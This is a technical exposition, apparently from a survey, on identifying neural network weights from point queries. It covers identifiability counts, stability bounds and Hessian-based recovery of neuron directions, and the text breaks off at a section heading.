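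The number 2P + 1 comes from counting dimensions. Lists of k points form a space of dimension kd. A list is bad if two networks that compute different functions agree at all k points. A pair of networks has 2P parameters. For each pair with different functions, the difference between the functions is analytic and not identically zero, so it vanishes on a set of dimension at most d − 1. All k points of a bad list must lie in such a set, so the bad lists have dimension at most 2P + k(d − 1), which is less than kd whenever k is greater than 2P.

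With 123 queries in the example, the bad lists have dimension at most 1,229 in a space of dimension 1,230, so a random list is bad with probability zero. With 122 queries, the bound and the dimension of the space are both 1,220, so the argument no longer works. For ReLU it fails with any number of queries, because two different hats agree on whole regions of dimension d.

The count holds for every setting of the parameters, including redundant ones. A network with fewer than m neurons is an m-neuron network with some output weights equal to zero, so the queries determine the function even if we know only an upper bound on the number of neurons.

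The weights can be determined only if the network is regular, meaning that no neuron's incoming weights are all zero, no neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, and no two neurons in the same layer have the same incoming weights and bias up to a sign. For shallow networks, these are Sussmann's conditions for irreducibility. Random weights are regular with probability one. Individual weights can be zero, so the theorem covers many pruned networks that Fefferman's hypotheses exclude. For regular networks, the uniqueness theorem of Vlačić and Bölcskei then determines the weights up to reordering of neurons and sign flips.

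### Could the list be shorter?

A universal list cannot be made much shorter without using special properties of the activation. Sarangi and colleagues study one-input networks that use sine as the activation in both the hidden layer and the output, and find two that compute different functions but agree at 2P − 2 points. If the points move slightly, the pair's 2P parameters can be adjusted so that the two networks still agree. A random list of 2P − 2 points therefore has a positive chance of failing. With one input and five neurons, P is 16, so 30 random points can fail, while 33 almost surely work. Sarangi and colleagues do not claim that tanh networks need as many.

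A shorter list is enough if it only has to work for one network. In practice, the unknown network is fixed before the investigator draws the points, so only the network it is compared with can vary. Replacing 2P by P in the dimension count shows that P + 1 random points (62 in the example) almost surely separate a given tanh network from all others of its size. This does not conflict with the sine example, because both networks there change with the list.

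Here is how the exact counts compare:

| List | Number of points | 10 inputs, 5 neurons | 100 inputs, 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, ReLU | (2m + 2)md | 600 | 510,000 |
| Explicit universal, tanh or sigmoid | (C(4m, 2)(d − 1) + 1) · 2^(2m) | 1,752,064 | about 2.5 × 10^36 |
| Random universal, tanh | 2P + 1 | 123 | 10,203 |
| Random for one fixed network, tanh | P + 1 | 62 | 5,102 |

Someone who can also read the outputs of the hidden neurons needs far fewer queries. Sarangi and colleagues observe that applying the inverse of tanh to a neuron's output gives the value of a·x + b, and so a linear equation in the unknowns a and b. With 10 inputs, each neuron has 11 unknowns, so 11 queries in general position are enough. For almost all weights, the same queries also give enough equations to solve for the output layer, which has only 6 unknowns. Much of the original problem's difficulty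 therefore comes from seeing only the sum of the neurons' outputs.

### From exact values to nearly exact values

These counts assume exact values. If two networks nearly agree on the list, their functions might still be far apart. The value of t³, for example, determines t, but the derivative is zero at t = 0, so an error of one millionth in the value can mean an error of 0.01 in t. A network would have a similar problem if some small change to its weights had no first-order effect on its function.

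Grohs and Trödler prove that this never happens at a regular setting of a tanh network. By the full-rank theorem, the P derivatives of f(x) with respect to the parameters, each taken as a function of x, are linearly independent exactly when the setting is regular. For a shallow network, the derivative is tanh(a_i·x + b_i) with respect to s_i, s_i tanh′(a_i·x + b_i) with respect to b_i, and 1 with respect to c. The derivatives with respect to the components of a_i are the b_i derivative multiplied by the corresponding components of x. Independence fails if s_i = 0, for example, because the derivative with respect to b_i is then zero. Changing the bias of a neuron with no output weight does not change f. ReLU networks never have full rank, because of their rescaling symmetry.

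The proof uses complex poles again. Suppose that some combination of the derivatives is zero everywhere, and follow it along a line x = x_0 + tv with t complex. Near a pole, tanh grows like one over the distance, but its derivative, 1 − tanh², grows like one over the distance squared. Take a neuron with infinitely many poles that no other neuron shares. Nothing can cancel the faster-growing part at these poles, so its coefficient must be zero there. For a shallow network, that coefficient is a linear function of t, so if it is zero at more than one pole, it is zero everywhere. This leaves only the slower-growing part from the change in s_i, which nothing can cancel either, so its coefficient is also zero. We can then remove this neuron and repeat the argument with the rest. Using d independent lines covers every component of the directions.

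In deep networks, the hard part is showing that every group of neurons in a layer includes one with such private poles. Grohs and Trödler say that a language model generated a proof sketch for this step from their outline, and that they then developed and verified the sketch.

A second application of the finite witness theorem shows that finitely many points are enough for full rank. For almost every list of 2P + 1 points, the matrix of derivatives at those points has rank P at every regular setting of the weights. Any small change to a regular network's weights therefore has a first-order effect on its output at at least one point on the list.

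### The stability inequality

Full rank leads to a guarantee for inexact values. Let K be a closed, bounded region of inputs that contains the list in its interior, and take any closed, bounded set of regular parameters. One such set limits every parameter to the range from −10 to 10, keeps each |s_i| and the length of each a_i at or above 0.1, and requires any two neurons to differ by at least 0.1, even after a sign flip. Grohs and Trödler prove that for almost every list x_1, ..., x_(2P+1) there is a constant δ > 0 such that any two networks f and f̃ in the set satisfy

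max_i |f(x_i) − f̃(x_i)| ≥ δ · max_(x in K) |f(x) − f̃(x)|.

For instance, if two networks differ by at most 0.001 at every point on the list, they differ by at most 0.001/δ anywhere in K. If each reading is within ε of the true value, and the investigator finds a network in the set that fits every reading to within η, then that network is within (ε + η)/δ of the true function throughout K.

The inequality is also useful when the unknown function is continuous but not a tanh network. If we choose the network in the set with the smallest maximum error on the list, its error on K is at most 1 + 2/δ times the smallest error that any network in the set could achieve there.

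The inequality shows stable recovery of the function, but not of the weights, because it bounds only the error in the output. The proof also bounds the error in the weights, but only for settings that are close together. The constant in this second bound gets worse as a setting approaches one that is not regular, as in the earlier example with output weights of 1000 and −1000.

To prove that δ is positive, Grohs and Trödler consider two cases. If two settings are close together, up to the symmetries, full rank ensures that the difference between the networks on the list is at least some fixed multiple of their difference on K. If the settings are not close, identifiability ensures that the networks disagree somewhere on the list. Their largest disagreement on the list varies continuously with the two settings, and the set of such pairs is closed and bounded, so the largest disagreement attains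 a minimum. This minimum is positive because the networks in every such pair disagree somewhere on the list.

The second step uses compactness, the property of closed, bounded sets that guarantees the minimum exists but does not show how large it is. Grohs and Trödler express a lower bound for δ in terms of this minimum and the smallest singular value of the derivative matrix, but do not estimate either. The size of δ matters in practice. If the combined error is one millionth and δ is 0.01, the function is accurate to 0.0001. If δ is 10^−9, the same bound allows an error of 1,000. The constant δ also depends on the list, so two lists that both identify every network can amplify errors by very different amounts. Rounding the values can be a serious obstacle, as Grohs and Trödler found in their earlier work on lower bounds.

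### Fitting the network to the values

It remains to find a network that matches the readings. The usual approach is to choose some initial weights and reduce the sum of squared errors,

½[(f̃(x_1) − f(x_1))² + ... + (f̃(x_(2P+1)) − f(x_(2P+1)))²],

by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short distance in the direction of steepest decrease. Grohs and Trödler prove that with exact values this converges to the correct weights, or to a symmetric copy of them, if the initial weights are close enough. Full rank makes the error surface curve upwards in every direction around a correct setting, like the bottom of a bowl, so each step reduces the distance to the correct setting by at least a fixed proportion. The theorem also allows the investigator to impose constraints on the weights, by moving to the nearest point of a convex set after each step, as long as the set contains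 the correct setting.

Convergence may be slow. Let s be the smallest singular value of the derivative matrix over the set of allowed weights, and M its largest. With the largest step size in the proof, each step multiplies the bound on the distance to the solution by 1 − s²/(2M²). If s is a hundredth of M, halving this bound takes about 14,000 steps. The theorem also covers the Gauss–Newton method, which approximates the network by a linear function of its weights at each step and solves the resulting least-squares problem. Close to the solution, this method converges much faster, and the fraction of the error left after each step shrinks towards zero.

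The theorem shows that a starting guess within some positive distance of a correct setting is close enough, but not how large that distance is. A random guess is unlikely to succeed even if the distance is generous. The example network has 61 parameters and 2^5 · 5! = 3,840 equivalent correct settings. If every parameter is between −1 and 1, and any start within distance 1 of a correct setting works, these 3,840 good regions together fill less than 10^−32 of the space. Gradient descent may also succeed from further away, but this theorem does not guarantee it. Using the network's structure is a more promising way to get a close start, for example by estimating the neurons' directions from second derivatives before fitting the other parameters.

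## Recovery from second derivatives with no more neurons than inputs

Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies developed a method that finds the neurons' directions without a good starting guess for the weights. It applies to sums of ridge functions, f(x) = g_1(a_1·x) + ... + g_m(a_m·x), whose directions a_i are linearly independent, so there are no more terms than inputs. The investigator does not need to know the profiles g_i, which can all be different. Such sums include shallow networks with smooth activations, where neurons that share a direction count as one term. Every direction in this section has length one, since the profile can absorb any other length.

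The method first uses gradients to find the span of the directions. It then uses Hessians to find the individual directions within that span, and finally measures each profile separately.

### From one neuron to several

The approach grew out of work on a single ridge function f(x) = g(a·x). According to *Approximation of Generalized Ridge Functions in High Dimensions* (2017), Cohen, Daubechies, DeVore, Kerkyacharian and Picard were the first to recover such functions from point queries. They assumed that the components of a are never negative and add up to 1, so f(t, ..., t) = g(t). One can therefore get the profile g from queries along the diagonal and then look for the direction a.

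Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral (2010), in *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions*, drop this assumption and reverse the order, estimating the direction a first and then the profile g. They pick random points on the unit sphere and estimate the slope of f at each point along several random directions. From these slopes they estimate the gradient g′(a·x)a at each point using compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a vector with few large components from few measurements. They keep the longest estimated gradient, because an error of a given size changes the direction of a long vector least. Dividing it by its length gives an estimate â of the direction, and the values f(tâ) then give the profile.

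If g′(0) is not zero and a has only a few large components, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of d. *Learning Non-Parametric Basis Independent Models from Point Queries via Low-Rank Methods* (Tyagi and Cevher, 2013) removes the restriction on the components, but the number of queries then grows in proportion to d.

Both papers also treat functions that depend arbitrarily on several linear combinations of the inputs, not only sums of functions of one combination each. Gradients then reveal the span of the directions, but no method can recover the directions themselves, because changing the unknown function can offset any rotation of them within the span. Individual neurons are recoverable because a network is a sum of functions of one variable each, and this structure shows in the second derivatives.

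### Finding the span and reducing the dimension

The method of Fornasier and colleagues begins with m_X random points on the unit sphere. It estimates the gradient at each point by finite differences, using d + 1 queries per point, and puts the estimates in the columns of a d-by-m_X matrix. Exact gradients would all lie in the span of a_1, ..., a_m, but finite-difference error moves the estimates slightly out of it.

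A singular value decomposition corrects for this by finding the m perpendicular directions that account for as much as possible of the total squared length of the columns. The singular values measure how much each direction accounts for. An investigator who does not know m can estimate it by looking for a sharp drop in the singular values, since those after the first m come from error alone.

Let B be the d-by-m matrix whose columns are these m perpendicular unit vectors. The function f̃(y) = f(By) has only m inputs. Since a_i·(By) = (Bᵀa_i)·y, it is also a sum of m ridge functions, with the same profiles but with directions Bᵀa_i. Querying f̃ at y means querying f at By. Multiplying an estimate of Bᵀa_i by B gives an estimate of a_i. The error in a_i is at most the error in the span plus the error from the smaller problem.

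This step saves a great many queries. Estimating one Hessian takes 501,501 queries with 1,000 inputs but only 231 with 20.

### An example with two cubic profiles

Once f has only m inputs, the method estimates its Hessian at m_X random points. As with the two tanh neurons earlier, the directions appear as rank-one combinations of Hessians. With cubic profiles, one can do the whole calculation by hand. Let

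f(x) = (a_1·x)³/6 + (a_2·x)³/6, with a_1 = (1, 0) and a_2 = (0.6, 0.8).

The second derivative of t³/6 is t, so the Hessian at x is (a_1·x)(a_1⊗a_1) + (a_2·x)(a_2⊗a_2). At the point (1, 1.75) the two inner products are 1 and 2, and at (2, −0.25) they are 2 and 1. The Hessians there are

H1 = a_1⊗a_1 + 2(a_2⊗a_2), with rows (1.72, 0.96) and (0.96, 1.28), and

H2 = 2(a_1⊗a_1) + a_2⊗a_2, with rows (2.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).

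The investigator sees only the numerical entries and looks for a combination H1 + tH2 whose determinant is zero:

det(H1 + tH2) = 1.28t² + 3.2t + 1.28 = 1.28(t + 1/2)(t + 2) = 0.

The solutions are t = −1/2 and t = −2. The matrix H1 − H2/2 has rows (0.54, 0.72) and (0.72, 0.96). Both are multiples of (0.6, 0.8), which is a_2 up to sign. The matrix H1 − 2H2 has rows (−3, 0) and (0, 0), which give a_1.

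The eigenvectors of H1 alone would again have given the wrong directions. They are perpendicular, at about (0.78, 0.62) and (−0.62, 0.78). The first is at 39 degrees to the horizontal axis, whereas a_1 and a_2 are at 0 and 53 degrees. No other decomposition of H1 could identify the right pair either, because H1 can be written as a mixture of two rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. A second Hessian resolves this only if it is not a multiple of the first, which is why the method fails for x_1² + x_2².

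### Why many Hessians are safer than one

Some earlier methods averaged second or third derivatives over all the inputs and decomposed the result. Principal Hessian directions, a method from statistics, uses the eigenvectors of the average Hessian. These are perpendicular to each other, so the method cannot find directions that are not perpendicular. The NN-LIFT algorithm uses third derivatives, which form a three-dimensional array of numbers, or tensor. Such a tensor can determine directions that are not perpendicular, and NN-LIFT's inventors took this as a reason to go beyond matrices. Fornasier and colleagues dispute that reason, since a whole space of matrices is enough to determine these directions.

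They also object to relying on any single matrix or tensor, because its decomposition may be unstable. For instance, in the cubic example the Hessian at −x is the negative of the Hessian at x, so the average over a circle around the origin is zero and contains no information about the directions. Averaging the Hessians of tanh neurons without biases fails for the same reason.

Nearly equal eigenvalues also make recovery unreliable. If the directions are perpendicular and all have the same coefficient, the Hessian is a multiple of the identity matrix. Every vector is then an eigenvector, so a tiny error in the entries determines which ones the computer returns. In general, the error in an eigenvector is roughly the error in the matrix divided by the gap between its eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue.

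A rank-one matrix a⊗a has one eigenvalue equal to 1 and all others equal to 0, so its gap is large and its leading eigenvector is stable. The gap of a single Hessian is fixed, but an investigator with a space of Hessians can search it for matrices whose leading eigenvector is stable. These are the rank-one matrices that contain the weights.

To find this space, the method writes the m² entries of each m-by-m Hessian as one column of another matrix. A second singular value decomposition then gives the m-dimensional space that best fits these columns. If the estimates are good, this space is close to the span of a_1⊗a_1, ..., a_m⊗a_m.

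### Searching the space for rank-one matrices

With many neurons, solving for zero determinants is impractical, so the method instead compares two measures of a matrix's size. For a symmetric matrix, the spectral norm is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The spectral norm is therefore never larger than the Frobenius norm, and they are equal only if at most one eigenvalue is nonzero.

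This turns the search into the problem of maximizing the spectral norm among all matrices in the space with Frobenius norm at most 1. Only rank-one matrices can reach a spectral norm of 1. In the cubic example, H1 and H2 each have eigenvalues of about 2.48 and 0.52. After rescaling to Frobenius norm 1, they each have spectral norm 0.979, while H1 − H2/2 has spectral norm 1.

If the space is exact and the directions are perpendicular, this search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best solution, as searches of this kind can in general. The eigenvalues of a matrix c_1(a_1⊗a_1) + ... + c_m(a_m⊗a_m) are then c_1, ..., c_m, and any other eigenvalues are zero. If at least two are nonzero, one can increase the size of the largest in absolute value and shrink another without changing the sum of squares, which raises the spectral norm. The only local maxima are therefore the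 matrices a_i⊗a_i and their negatives.

Fornasier and colleagues extend this to directions that are nearly perpendicular. Let r be the distance from the directions to the closest set of m perpendicular unit vectors w_1, ..., w_m, meaning the smallest possible value of

(|a_1 − w_1|² + ... + |a_m − w_m|²)^(1/2),

and let η be the error in the estimated space of matrices. If 4r + η is less than 1/(cm), for a certain constant c larger than 6, then every local maximum leads to a true direction. Its leading eigenvector is within 5(4r + η) of some a_i, up to sign.

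This condition is strict. With 20 neurons, r would have to be below about 0.002. In the cubic example, r is 0.45, far too large for the theorem, but the only local maxima are still the correct ones. According to the paper, its bounds overestimate the actual error, and in its simulations the search succeeds with directions much further from perpendicular than the theorem allows.

The search starts with a random matrix in the estimated space. Each step multiplies the matrix's largest singular value by a fixed number greater than 1, rescales the matrix to Frobenius norm 1, and replaces it with the closest matrix in that space. Suppose the directions are perpendicular, the multiplier is 2, and the first matrix has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.6. The next matrices have eigenvalues of about (0.94, 0.35), (0.98, 0.18) and (0.996, 0.09). The ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first halves each time,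 so the matrix quickly approaches rank one.

The convergence theorem for an inexact space applies only if the starting matrix has a spectral norm above 0.71. With 20 perpendicular directions, fewer than one random start in a hundred meets this condition. Each run finds only one direction, and different runs may find the same one, so finding all 20 takes about 72 runs on average if every direction is equally likely. These runs take computing time but no further queries.

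### Whitening

Linearly independent directions can be far from perpendicular, so the method first applies a change of coordinates known as whitening. It needs a matrix of the form

G = λ_1(a_1⊗a_1) + ... + λ_m(a_m⊗a_m)

in which every λ_i is positive. The investigator can recognize such a matrix without knowing the directions. When the directions are linearly independent, a mixture of this form has only positive eigenvalues exactly when all its coefficients are positive.

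Let G = UDUᵀ, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors of G and D is the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues, and let W = D^(−1/2)Uᵀ. Then WGWᵀ is the identity matrix. It is also the sum of the rank-one matrices made from the vectors √λ_i·Wa_i, and m such matrices can add up to the identity only if the vectors are perpendicular and have length one. The investigator then studies f(Wᵀx), which has the directions Wa_i. Its Hessians have the form WHWᵀ, where H is a Hessian of the original function, so the existing estimates can be reused.

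In the cubic example, one can take G = (H1 + H2)/3, which equals a_1⊗a_1 + a_2⊗a_2. Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and W has rows (0.71, 0.35) and (−0.71, 1.41). The new directions are

Wa_1 = (0.71, −0.71) and Wa_2 = (0.71, 0.71),

which are perpendicular. WH1Wᵀ has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and its eigenvectors lie along exactly these two directions. Multiplying them by the inverse of W gives back a_1 and a_2. The eigenvectors of H1, which were wrong in the original coordinates, are right in the new ones.

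The second Hessian is still needed, because G comes from both. Whitening with H1 alone would turn H1 into the identity matrix, whose eigenvectors are arbitrary.

With estimated Hessians, the choice of G matters. Fornasier and colleagues choose the matrix of Frobenius norm 1 in the estimated space whose smallest eigenvalue is as large as possible. This is a convex optimization problem, so any local solution is also the best one overall. If the estimated space has error η and the smallest eigenvalue of G is γ, the whitened directions, rescaled to length one, are within

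√2 · η · (Frobenius norm of G)/γ

of a set of perpendicular unit vectors. For the G in the example, the last factor is about 4. If a_1 and a_2 were only 8 degrees apart, with an inner product of 0.99, the same choice of G would give a factor of about 199. Whitening therefore covers all linearly independent directions in principle, but nearly parallel ones require a much more accurate estimate of the space.

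### Reading off the profiles

Once the directions are available, one can isolate each neuron by moving the input in a way that affects no other neuron. For each j, there is a vector b_j in their span whose inner product with a_j is 1 and whose inner product with every other direction is 0. These vectors form the dual basis (and are unrelated to the biases). If f(0) has been subtracted and every profile is zero at zero, then

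f(tb_j) = g_1(0) + ... + g_j(t) + ... + g_m(0) = g_j(t).

In the cubic example, the dual basis is (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Querying f at (t, −0.75t) gives t³/6, with no contribution from the second neuron. Querying f at (0, 1.25t) gives the second profile.

Dual vectors are longer than the directions unless the directions are perpendicular, and they are very long when the directions are nearly parallel. Both dual vectors here have length 1.25, so queries inside the unit ball cover the profiles only for t between −0.8 and 0.8. Covering the rest requires queries outside the ball.

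When the directions are only estimated, each measured profile includes small contributions from the other neurons. Fornasier and colleagues show that if the directions are close to perpendicular and their total error is at most 1, the resulting error in f is at most about 5C_2 times that total, where C_2 bounds the second derivatives of the profiles. If C_2 = 1 and the total error is 0.001, the recovered function is within about 0.005 of f everywhere in the unit ball. The bound holds even for the worst input, whereas many results about training networks bound only the average squared error.

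If f is a network with a known activation σ, each profile has the form sσ(ℓt + b) plus a constant, where ℓ is the length of the neuron's weight vector before normalization. Finding the neuron's remaining parameters then requires fitting a curve in one variable, which is much easier than fitting the whole network at once.

### The main theorem

The main theorem for active sampling combines these steps. It assumes that:

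- f is a sum of m ridge functions, with m ≤ d, on a region slightly larger than the unit ball;
- the directions a_1, ..., a_m are linearly independent;
- every profile is three times continuously differentiable on an interval slightly larger than [−1, 1];
- two averaged matrices, J[f] and H_2[f], both have rank m;
- the investigator can query f without error.

Under these conditions, the method can approximate all the directions up to sign, and f itself throughout the unit ball, to any desired accuracy. It uses at most

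m_X[(d + 1) + (m + 1)(m + 2)/2]

queries and succeeds with a probability that approaches 1 as m_X grows. The first term in the brackets pays for a gradient in d dimensions and the second for a Hessian in m dimensions. For d = 1,000 and m = m_X = 20, the count is 20 × (1,001 + 231) = 24,640. Without the reduction to 20 dimensions, the Hessians alone would take about 10 million queries.

Using more locations makes recovery more likely to succeed but not more accurate. The accuracy depends on the step size in the finite differences, which can be arbitrarily small when the function values are exact. Tanh and the sigmoid satisfy the condition on the derivatives, but ReLU does not.

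### What the rank conditions mean

J[f] is the average of ∇f(x)⊗∇f(x) over the unit sphere, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of f at x. If the directions a_i are linearly independent, J[f] has rank m when the gradients over the sphere span the same space as the directions. This fails only if some weighted sum of the slopes g_i′(a_i·x), with fixed weights that are not all zero, is zero at every point of the sphere. For example, it fails if one profile is constant. It also fails if two profiles, say g_1 and g_2, are straight lines, because those two neurons then contribute the same combination of a_1 and a_2 to the gradient at every point.

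H_2[f] (unrelated to the matrix H2 in the example) does the same for Hessians. At each point of the unit sphere in m dimensions, we write the Hessian as a list of m² numbers and take the outer product of the list with itself, which gives an m²-by-m² matrix. H_2[f] is the average of these matrices over the sphere. Its rank is m if the Hessians span the space of linear combinations of a_1⊗a_1, ..., a_m⊗a_m. This condition fails if even one profile is a straight line, because its second derivative is zero, or if two profiles are quadratic, because their contributions to the Hessian stay in a fixed ratio.

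Both matrices average products of a quantity with itself, so positive and negative contributions do not cancel as they do in an average Hessian. In the cubic example, the average Hessian over the unit circle is zero, but H_2[f] has rank two, with nonzero singular values of 1.088 and 0.128.

### How a small singular value weakens the result

Having rank m only guarantees that the mth singular value is not zero. How far it is from zero determines how well the method works. For J[f], this value, α, is the average squared slope of f along whichever direction in the span shows up least in the gradients. Fornasier and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated span is at most

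2C_2εm/(√(α(1 − s)) − C_2εm),

where ε is the step size and s is any number between 0 and 1. A larger s makes the error bound weaker but the probability of success higher. The error here is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the projections onto the true and estimated spans, which for two 20-dimensional spaces is at most 6.3. With m = 20, C_2 = 1, ε = 0.0001 and s = 1/2, the bound depends on α as follows:

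| α | Bound on the error in the span |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.0001 | 0.8 |
| 0.00001 | 17 (no information) |

The bound for the space of Hessians has the same form, with α_2, the mth singular value of H_2[f], in place of α. Nearly parallel directions make α_2 small. It is 0.128 in the cubic example, where the inner product of the directions is 0.6, but would be 0.0001 if the inner product were 0.99. A smaller step can compensate if the function values are exact, but small steps amplify noise. The mth singular value of the matrix of estimated gradients is also small when α is, which gives the investigator some warning.

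A small α also means that the method needs more locations. The theorem bounds the probability that the gradient step fails by

m · exp(−m_X α s²/(2m²C_1²)),

where C_1 bounds the slopes of the profiles. For m = m_X = 20 this is more than 12 for every network, so it says nothing about the example with 24,640 queries. Even with α = C_1² and s = 1/2, it takes about 24,300 locations to bring the bound below 1%. At 1,232 queries each, that is about 30 million queries. A sharper version for nearly perpendicular directions needs about 1,200 locations, or 1.5 million queries. That roughly m locations are enough is a finding from simulations, and the theorem does not establish it.

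Having more inputs also makes the m directions harder to distinguish. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost every point is nearly at right angles to any given direction. With 1,000 inputs, a_i·x is typically about 0.03, so most queries sample the profiles close to zero. The gradient is then almost the same at every point, and only its small variations distinguish the directions. Tyagi and Cevher prove that α shrinks in proportion to 1/d if, for instance, the gradient at the origin is zero and the Hessian there has rank m. In their analysis the number of locations grows like (m log m)/α, so it grows in proportion to d, and the total number of queries grows in proportion to d². The second stage avoids this problem because it takes place in m dimensions.

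For some functions α is so small that recovery becomes hopeless. Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral give the example of a single neuron with the profile

g(t) = 8(t − 1/2)³ for t ≥ 1/2, and g(t) = 0 otherwise.

The function reaches the value 1 at x = a, but on the unit sphere it is zero outside a small cap around a. With 1,000 inputs, the cap covers less than 10^−54 of the sphere. Since exponentially many such caps fit on the sphere without overlapping, any method would need exponentially many queries to tell this function from zero. If g is smooth near zero and its first M derivatives vanish there, α shrinks at least as fast as d^(−M). One suggested remedy is to query on a larger sphere, where a·x takes a wider range of values.

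### Passive sampling with a known input density

Under passive sampling, averages take the place of finite differences, and integration by parts supplies them. Let φ be a smooth function that is zero outside the unit ball. Then

∫ ∇f(x)φ(x) dx = −∫ f(x)∇φ(x) dx.

The left side is the integral of the gradient of f weighted by φ, and the right side uses only values of f. If the inputs have density p, the average of −f(x)∇φ(x)/p(x) over many samples approaches this integral. In one dimension, if the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, so that p = 1/2, and φ(t) = 1 − t², we average 4t·f(t). For f(t) = 3t, which has slope 3, the expected value is 4, and this equals the integral of 3(1 − t²) from −1 to 1. For normally distributed inputs, choosing φ = p gives Stein's lemma.

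Each such average is a mixture of the directions a_1, ..., a_m, just like an ordinary gradient. Using many functions φ, each concentrated in a different part of the ball, gives many different mixtures from the same samples. Similarly, averaging f(x)∇²φ(x)/p(x), where ∇²φ is the Hessian of φ, gives mixtures of the matrices a_i⊗a_i. The search for rank-one matrices then proceeds as before, with rank conditions on the averaged derivatives instead of on J[f] and H_2[f].

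Averaging also removes noise. Fornasier and colleagues allow each function value to contain an independent, bounded random error with mean zero. Their formulas have no small step size that would amplify these errors.

The drawback is the number of samples needed. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. The number of inputs appears in the bound only inside a logarithm, but it also affects α and the size of ∇φ/p. For inputs spread evenly over the unit ball and the simplest possible neuron, f(x) = a·x, Fornasier and colleagues show that with a single radially symmetric φ these quantities contribute a factor of at least (d + 1)². With 1,000 inputs, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, their bound requires about 260 billion samples, although 1,000 exact values in general position determine a linear function.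 The bound is very pessimistic in this case and gives little idea of how many samples a real network would need.

The investigator must also know the density p, because the formulas divide by it. Where inputs are rare, p is small and a single sample can dominate the average, so φ has to be even smaller there. If p is unknown, Fornasier and colleagues suggest estimating it from the data first. This is hard for inputs such as photographs, which have thousands of pixels each. Any error in the estimated density carries over to the estimated directions.

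## Recovery with more neurons than inputs, with biases, and with further layers

The method of Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies does not work when a network has more neurons than inputs. At most d vectors can be linearly independent in d dimensions, so if m is larger than d, some direction is a linear combination of the others. Whitening then fails, because no change of coordinates can make more than d directions perpendicular to each other. There is also no dual basis, so the investigator cannot change the input in a way that affects only one neuron.

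### Room for more directions

For a network with d inputs, the gradient has d entries, while the Hessian, a symmetric d-by-d matrix, has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which is 5,050 for 100 inputs. The matrices a_i⊗a_i can therefore be linearly independent even when the directions a_i are not.

For example, a network with three inputs might have four neurons with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1)/√3. The fourth direction is a combination of the first three, but the four matrices are independent, because the first three are diagonal and the fourth has 1/3 in every entry. Their span consists of the symmetric matrices whose off-diagonal entries are all equal. If u⊗u is one of these, then u_1u_2 = u_1u_3 = u_2u_3. If these products are nonzero, then u_1 = u_2 = u_3. If they are zero, then at most one component of u is nonzero. The only rank-one matrices in the span are therefore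 multiples of the original four, so the span determines all four directions.

Counting equations suggests that the directions can be recovered for up to about d²/2 neurons. Ignoring its length, a vector u has d − 1 free parameters. For u⊗u to lie in an m-dimensional space of matrices, these parameters must satisfy d(d + 1)/2 − m equations. If m is at most d(d − 1)/2, there are more equations than parameters, so one would expect only the true directions to be solutions. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* quotes a theorem that confirms this for random directions when m is below d(d − 1)/2, which is 4,950 for 100 inputs. With more neurons, false solutions can appear. With d(d + 1)/2 neurons, which is also close to d²/2, the matrices generally fill the whole space, so every u⊗u is a solution and the Hessians contain no information about the directions.

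This limit applies only to methods based on second derivatives. The function an irreducible tanh network computes determines its weights, no matter how many neurons the network has.

### The network and its biases

Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient identification of wide shallow neural networks with biases*, give an algorithm for networks of the form

f(x) = σ(a_1·x + b_1) + ... + σ(a_m·x + b_m).

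Every output weight is 1, there is no constant c, and the directions are independent random points on the unit sphere. The investigator knows σ and m and can query f without error. Since the output weights are fixed at 1, reversing the sign of a tanh neuron is no longer a symmetry, so the algorithm also has to find the sign of each direction.

In the earlier method, the investigator did not have to treat the biases separately because they were part of the unknown profiles, which were measured one at a time. Without a dual basis, the profiles cannot be measured this way, so the biases become separate unknowns. Leaving them out would be a serious restriction, because a tanh network of this form without biases is always zero at x = 0 and cannot approximate any continuous function that is nonzero there.

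A bias is commonly treated as one more weight by adding an input that always equals 1, since a_i·x + b_i is the inner product of (a_i, b_i) and (x, 1). Fornasier and colleagues reject this because the longer vectors (a_i, b_i) are not close enough to perpendicular. If two neurons both have a bias of 0.5, including the biases adds 0.25 to the inner product of their weight vectors regardless of the number of inputs d, while the inner product of two random directions shrinks as d grows. The investigator also cannot vary the extra input, so adding it does not change the Hessian with respect to the real inputs.

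### What the theorem assumes

The activation must again have three continuous derivatives, which must now be bounded everywhere. The biases must lie in a range from −b_max to b_max on which σ″ is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, so that σ″(b) determines b. For tanh, b_max can be up to about 0.66. Beyond that, two biases can give the same value. For example, tanh″ is about −0.53 at both 0.3 and 1.16. For the sigmoid, the limit is twice as large, about 1.32. (The paper gives 1.5, which is slightly too high.) σ′ also must not change sign on this range, and it must not be a polynomial of degree 3 or less.

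The condition on the Hessians is the same as the earlier one on H_2[f], except that the average is over standard normal inputs in d dimensions instead of the unit sphere in m dimensions. The mth eigenvalue must be at least some α > 0. These inputs have length about √d, so a_i·x is typically about 1, and the queries reach well into the curved part of the activation. Fornasier and colleagues sketch an argument that α does not shrink as d and m grow if the directions are random, but their theorem assumes the condition.

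Incoherence takes the place of linear independence. Unit vectors are incoherent if their pairwise inner products are all small. Among 1,000 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical inner product has size 0.1, and the largest of the half-million is usually about 0.45. The inner product of the matrices a_i⊗a_i and a_j⊗a_j is (a_i·a_j)², which averages 0.01, so the matrices are much closer to perpendicular than the vectors. For random directions with m well below d², the following properties hold with high probability:

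- every (a_i·a_j)² is at most a constant times log(m)/d;
- the directions in any group of up to about d/log(m) are nearly perpendicular;
- no a_i⊗a_i is close to a combination of the others.

The proof uses the randomness of the directions only to establish these properties, so the method could also work for other weights that have them.

### Climbing to the directions

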